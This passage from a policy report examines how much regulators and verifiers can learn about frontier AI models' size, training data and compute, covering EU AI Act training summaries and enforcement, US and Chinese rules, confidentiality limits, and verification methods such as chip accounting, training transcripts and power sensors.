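OpenAI also applies its summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if the content would be identical, but the developer must state clearly which versions it covers. If the developer trains a model further on new data that changes the summary, it should publish an update at least every six months. Anyone reading the Astra summary next year will need to check its date to know whether it describes the model then on sale.

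The answers to simple yes-or-no questions may be the most informative. Maynard highlights the questions about user data. OpenAI and Meta disclosed that they train on data from people who use their products, while the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 said they do not.

A research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), has graded many of these documents. In a version from late 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and gives 64 of them one grade for transparency and another for usefulness:

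| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C or C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A or B+ | A+ |

According to AIAL's notes, the GPT-5.5 summary followed the template's structure but received a low grade for giving general answers where the template encourages detail. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* similarly criticizes Anthropic for describing no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

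These grades don't measure whether developers disclose a model's scale. DeepSeek got a lower transparency grade than OpenAI, even though it publishes parameter counts for the model it was graded on, DeepSeek-V4, and OpenAI publishes none for Astra.

AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's, including GPT-5.6 Sol. IBM has four and Writer has two, although these companies had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. AIAL calls this analysis preliminary and says that finding the summaries was its hardest task, so it may have missed some.

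Developers were slow to comply before the Commission could fine them. The duty began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the model cards for both described the training data only briefly, much like those for earlier models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. It is marked as the first version and dated 2 July 2026, at least seven months after the launch and one month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

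### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

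The AI Office sent its first requests within the month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

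Accounts differ on what the larger group had to answer. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said they concerned safety and security. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

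The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither Mondaq nor Uuk mentions a question about parameters, tokens or compute. The AI Office may have privately asked for the full documentation form, but its known priorities are safety incidents and missing summaries.

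If the AI Office did receive a compute figure, it would have to decide whether to believe the figure. When a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Such tests can measure a model's abilities but not how much compute went into training it, because two models with the same abilities can differ widely in training compute.

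Uuk describes an open letter in which the European organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example those about compute.

The public summary gets a lighter check. The AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works were in the training data. A rightsholder who suspects a summary is incomplete has to ask the developer or go to court.

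### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training activities, security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, which would have helped officials estimate the largest possible training runs. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

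California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model covering, for example, its intended uses and the languages it supports. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require any of these documents to include the compute total.

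SB 53 may still give outsiders a lower limit on a model's training compute. If a developer says it is publishing a report because the law classes its new model as a frontier model, it confirms that training took more than 10^26 operations. A cautious company can avoid revealing this by publishing the same kind of report for all its models.

California's AB 2013, in force since the same date, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data is copyrighted and the number of data points. Developers may give the number as a general range, and the statute doesn't limit how wide that range can be.

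xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation and violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. xAI has since ticked a size range for Grok 4.5 on the EU's form, so it can't easily argue that a range this wide is a valuable secret. Its objection is stronger for the names of datasets, which the EU form lets developers withhold when they got the data privately.

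New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to disclose parameter counts, token counts or compute totals. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. If the auditors only have to judge whether a developer followed its own safety plan, they will have no reason to check its training compute.

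Congress could override state laws like these. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation to replace them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Without the state laws, outsiders would lose safety documents and data summaries but very little information about scale, because none of the American laws requires a precise figure for size, data or compute.

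### China

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, and how its algorithms work, if regulators ask during an inspection. No American state has given its regulators this power. The measures don't mention training compute or specify how precise the answers must be. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, so the public learns nothing from these answers, though Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of the same figures voluntarily.

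### Figures that no regulator receives

In the EU, regulators can obtain information that developers no longer publish. The AI Office has the right to obtain more about GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI published about GPT-3, because the documentation form covers training time and chips as well as size, data and compute. But nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI knows whether the AI Office has used that right, so OpenAI may be the only one with the figures.

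OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing figures on their models' size and training, and the US federal reporting requirement lapsed. The states that passed new laws require safety documents instead of these figures. None of these laws gives American officials a standing right to know Astra's training compute.

Even a complete EU form would leave out figures that matter for estimating scale, such as the active parameter count and the share of compute used for reinforcement learning. A model that a company never sells or uses in the EU may be outside the rules, however much compute its training took.

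### Passing the figures to another country

If governments agreed to limit training, someone would have to compare declarations across borders, but a regulator that holds the figures can't freely share them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The *Model Documentation Form* applies this protection to everything a developer files on it.

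Under draft procedural rules for the Commission's investigations, AI developers could see the case file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

Article 78 has an exception for foreign regulators. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a non-EU country's regulators if the exchange is necessary and they have an agreement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could therefore share Astra's compute figure with a British or Japanese regulator under such an agreement. The United States and China would each have to negotiate an agreement too, and each would be requesting confidential information about its own companies or the other's.

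The exception doesn't mention international organisations. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. As Article 78 is worded, the Commission could give a developer's confidential figures to a national regulator but not to such a board. The board's founders would have to get the developers' consent, persuade the EU to change the law, or require the companies to provide the figures directly.

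## How much a verifier can conclude from what remains

An agreement to limit training would need someone to judge how much compute was used to train a model. Without the developer's help, a verifier has to rely mainly on what the developer has released. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, but if a model is available only inside the company, outsiders may have only an announcement. They can't measure the training compute directly in either case.

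A verifier with legal powers could also demand records, inspect data centres and attach sensors to chips, whatever developers publish. But researchers have tested most of these methods only on small models or not at all, and the methods work only on chips the verifier knows about.

### From open weights to unreleased models

| Case | Size | Data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with a full report (Apertus) | Certain: anyone can count the parameters | Fairly firm: the developers state 15 trillion tokens and published enough to rebuild the data | Fairly firm: stated as 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is consistent with 6ND |
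| Open weights without a report | Certain, but only for the released model | Weak: tests can detect some texts but can't count the tokens | Very weak: no published test shows how accurate an estimate from the weights would be |
| API-only (GPT-6 Astra) | Weak: estimates for one model can differ tenfold | Weak: OpenAI's EU summary gives "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text | Weak: an estimate may be off by a factor of 10 or 30, if there is one |
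| Unreleased (OpenAI's mathematics model) | Unknown | Unknown | Almost unknown: the company's total computing power gives a loose upper limit |

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, but didn't disclose the model's name. OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Press reports from that week include no parameter count, token count or training compute, and outsiders had neither the weights nor API access.

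The only compute figure OpenAI published is that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. This figure covers running the model, not training it, and only OpenAI knows how many operations an hour of ChatGPT Pro represents. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had recommended publishing the model's name, the prompts and the compute used. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the compute for individual problems.

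Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says an internal model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". It's unclear whether this means the model's whole training or only a late stage. Even if it means all of it, half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at 35% utilisation. A verifier couldn't tell from this whether the model had passed a limit of, say, 10^26 FLOP set by an agreement.

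Outsiders can at least check the mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a computer-verifiable version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But a correct proof doesn't reveal the size of the model that wrote it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wouldn't accept that a single agent had solved the problems in one attempt until OpenAI released the model and others replicated the results.

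The public knows about this model only because OpenAI announced it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier who examines only public products will miss whatever a developer uses internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the verifier's tests and tamper with the answers.

### Deciding whether a model passed a limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a verifier estimates that a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the limit, but whether it shows that the developer complied depends on how accurate the estimate is. Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to 90% ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. Even the narrowest range, a factor of 3, would run from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the limit.

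| Error factor | Range around 4 × 10^25 | Chance that the model passed 10^26 | Estimate needed to be confident that it did | Estimate needed to be confident that it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 | 9% | 3 × 10^26 or more | 3.3 × 10^25 or less |
| 10 | 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^26 | 26% | 10^27 or more | 10^25 or less |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27 | 33% | 3 × 10^27 or more | 3.3 × 10^24 or less |

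The chances in the third column assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the verifier has no other evidence. To be 95% sure that the model passed the limit of 10^26, the verifier needs an estimate of at least 10^26 multiplied by the error factor, so that the whole range is above the limit. The figure is 95% because the range covers 90% of errors and half of the remaining 10% fall on each side of it.

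Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 would show that xAI had passed the limit if the estimate were accurate to within a factor of 3, but not if it were accurate only to within a factor of 10.

If a verifier waits for this much confidence and the error factor is 10, a developer could train a model with ten times the permitted compute and still have an even chance of escaping an accusation, because the verifier's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

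The verifier could instead use estimates to decide where to investigate. A 26% chance of a violation is a poor basis for sanctions but could well justify an inspection. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

Combining estimates would help if their errors were independent. Two estimates each accurate to within a factor of 10 would together be accurate to within about a factor of 5, so a combined estimate of about 5 × 10^26 would be enough for an accusation. But researchers often test different methods on the same published models, so the methods may share errors.

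### The loss of reference models

Researchers test a method's accuracy on reference models, whose true figures they know. Since the leading closed developers stopped publishing these figures, new reference models have been mostly open-weight or smaller than the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is among the largest, with training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical limit of 10^26 FLOP is 2.6 times that amount, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 13 times that amount. A method might be accurate to within a factor of 3 up to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B and much less accurate above it, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

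Closed models may also differ from open ones in ways unrelated to scale. If closed developers could reach the same benchmark scores with a third of the compute, a method fitted to open models would overestimate the compute of every closed model by a factor of three. Researchers who tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time would not detect this error, however many open models they used. The error factors in the table above are therefore uncertain themselves, and probably most uncertain for the models that an agreement would cover.

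A few true figures from closed developers would greatly help researchers test their estimation methods. OpenAI confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured, which showed that their method worked on closed models. If OpenAI also published GPT-5.5's parameter count, researchers could rule out most of the scoring rules that Bojie Li tried and use the others on new models with more confidence.

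A regulator could do some of this work in private. The EU's AI Office could request compute figures for several closed models, test the outside methods on them, and publish the average error. It would have to average across several models, because anyone who knew the estimate and the error for one model could work out that model's compute.

### Why silence is hard to contradict

Suppose a developer declares that it trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the verifier estimates 10^26, accurate to within a factor of 3. The verifier's range is then 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. The declared figure is below this range, so the verifier has evidence of a false declaration and a reason to investigate, even though the estimate doesn't show that the developer passed the limit of 10^26. If the developer had declared nothing, the same estimate would show only that the model might have passed the limit.

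An employee who knows the true figures can also expose a false statement by the company, but there is no false statement to expose if the company has only declined to answer.

If an agreement required developers to declare these figures, silence would be a breach. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. Developers outside such an agreement are usually free to withhold the figures, so their silence is not a sign of guilt.

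### Why a verifier might not need public figures

The decline in published figures may matter much less to a verifier than it first appears, because nobody independently verified the figures that developers used to volunteer, including those for GPT-3. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) similarly describes developers' claims about training data in model cards as "general and unverifiable". A government willing to break an agreement would presumably also be willing to publish a false number.

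Even accurate figures for a published model can't show that its developer didn't secretly train another one. To rule that out, a verifier has to account for the chips the developer could have used.

An agreement could also compel developers to declare what they no longer volunteer. The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe starts with confidential declarations from organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips. The declarations would cover model weights, training data, code and hardware use, so the verifier would learn far more than the public ever learned about GPT-3. It would then check that:

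- the declared work happened as described
- the declared work followed the rules
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work
- there were no large undeclared collections of chips

Developers could protect their secrets by running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This would meet much of the commercial objection to disclosure. Baker and colleagues include a duty to publish training compute among the rules that a verifier could check this way, which could make published figures more trustworthy than GPT-3's were.

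### Accounting for chip time

Cloud companies hold some of the necessary records because they bill customers for their use of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies calculate each customer's total compute from the chips used and the time they ran. They would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors. The AI developer would not have to provide anything, but a customer could split a training run among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information. A developer that trains in its own data centres would have to supply the records itself.

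*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, and examine activity logs and records of training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how an operator could use such records to show that it hadn't broken a compute limit, by accounting for enough of its chips' use that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run.

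To rule out a hidden training run, the records of chip use would have to be very complete. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for about 91% of them to rule out a run of that size. A country with a million H100s would have to account for about 99%, since a violator could use a little chip time at each data centre.

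Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately. Confirming what the chips computed is harder. One way is to rerun part of the declared work, but this needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Checking the record of a training run

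Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. At random times, each chip's built-in software would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. If an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the training run it came from. The verifier would rerun short parts of the training to test whether the transcript was genuine, then use it to work out how much compute the run used.

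This requires the developer to use chips with secure logging software, store the transcripts, and give inspectors access to any chips the inspectors select. Governments would also have to keep a register of who owns each chip.

The number of chips to inspect depends on q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−fT))

H is the compute limit, a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, T is the number of days between rounds of inspection, C is the total number of chips, and f is the number of copies each chip saves per day. To have a probability p of finding at least one chip with evidence, inspectors need to sample

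s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips in each round. Shavit uses the speed of an H100, monthly rounds, one saved copy every ten days and a 90% chance of detection. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 20.2 million chips, a recent estimate of the world's stock, this comes to about 1,270 chips a month, or 15,400 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as he assumes, 16 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 in 2021.

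The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation. That factor of two is much smaller than the factors of 10 or 30 for many outside estimates, and the verifier knows it in advance. Coverage is a larger problem, because many existing chips lack the necessary security features and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt.

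He also left open how to detect a fake transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers several tests. One relies on a model's memorization of a text being strongest just after training on it. Each saved copy should therefore show the strongest memorization of the latest part of the data, and copies the developer made up won't show this pattern. Another test requires the order of the data to depend on a hash of the whole dataset, so a developer can't choose data afterwards to fit a finished model. The verifier can also rerun suspicious segments of the training and compare the results with the saved copies.

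The new tests would use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is still four times the compute used to train GPT-3. Retraining segments would add to this.

A developer that wanted to hide compute would train on more data than it declared. The memory test can't detect the extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to look for, but retraining can. If half of the segments included hidden data and the verifier retrained five at random, it would have a 97% chance of choosing at least one that included hidden data. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape detection. That matters more for a ban on particular data than for a compute limit, since a developer would need a lot of extra data to go far over the limit.

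These tests need the full training data, the code, saved copies of the model and hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, that run took 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about one 15-millionth of the hypothetical limit. The largest model they examined had a billion parameters. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the data in advance. For a reasoning model, this could leave a large part of the compute unchecked.

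### Sensors in the data centre

Electricity meters can show that a site is doing a great deal of computing. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other demanding work, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

Sensors on individual chips may be able to distinguish training from running a finished model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He fitted a detector to recordings of the work the operator had declared, which was running a finished model or sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when he disguised the training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work,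 with a median delay of three seconds.

The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method needs an accurate declaration and enough access to the hardware to record the declared work. If the recording is incomplete or corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training.

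A verifier could also record the data passing between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. These records would provide raw evidence for checking declarations but wouldn't reveal undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around most technical methods until there is much more research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff would take less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

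### Chips that nobody declares

All of these methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips can't rule out training in secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

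Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified the data centres that house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 35% utilisation, one site of that size would need about 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten working together would need about 33 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that violations that split training across several sites are becoming more practical as methods for doing so advance.

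Good outside estimates of training compute might help a verifier find a secret data centre, although published figures wouldn't reveal one. If a company released a model that seemed to have taken much more compute than its declared chips could supply, the verifier would have a reason to look for undeclared chips. The estimates would have to be accurate enough to distinguish hidden chips from a more efficient training method, and researchers can't establish that accuracy without recent models whose training compute is known. The argument that a verifier doesn't need public figures is therefore least convincing for hidden chips.

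### Researchers outside and inspectors inside

Outside researchers lose the most when developers stop publishing. They have no right to inspect chips or read training transcripts, and most of these proposals would give information only to a verifier. If a regulator announced that a model was below a limit, researchers would have to trust the announcement.

A verifier with legal access would lose much less, at least for future models, because it could demand the figures and check them. Its main direct loss would be on models trained before the agreement. Shavit's method and the tests by Choi and colleagues need records that developers must create and save during training. Without those records, the verifier may have only the company's word, given when the company knows what depends on the answer. A figure published years earlier might also be false, but the company couldn't have tailored it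 to the agreement.

Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts now. A later verifier could use a hash to confirm that the company hadn't changed the transcript since publishing the hash. The verifier would still have to test whether the transcript was genuine in the first place, and the hash wouldn't show whether the company had trained other models in secret. It also wouldn't help outside researchers or competitors, because it doesn't reveal a model's size, data or compute.
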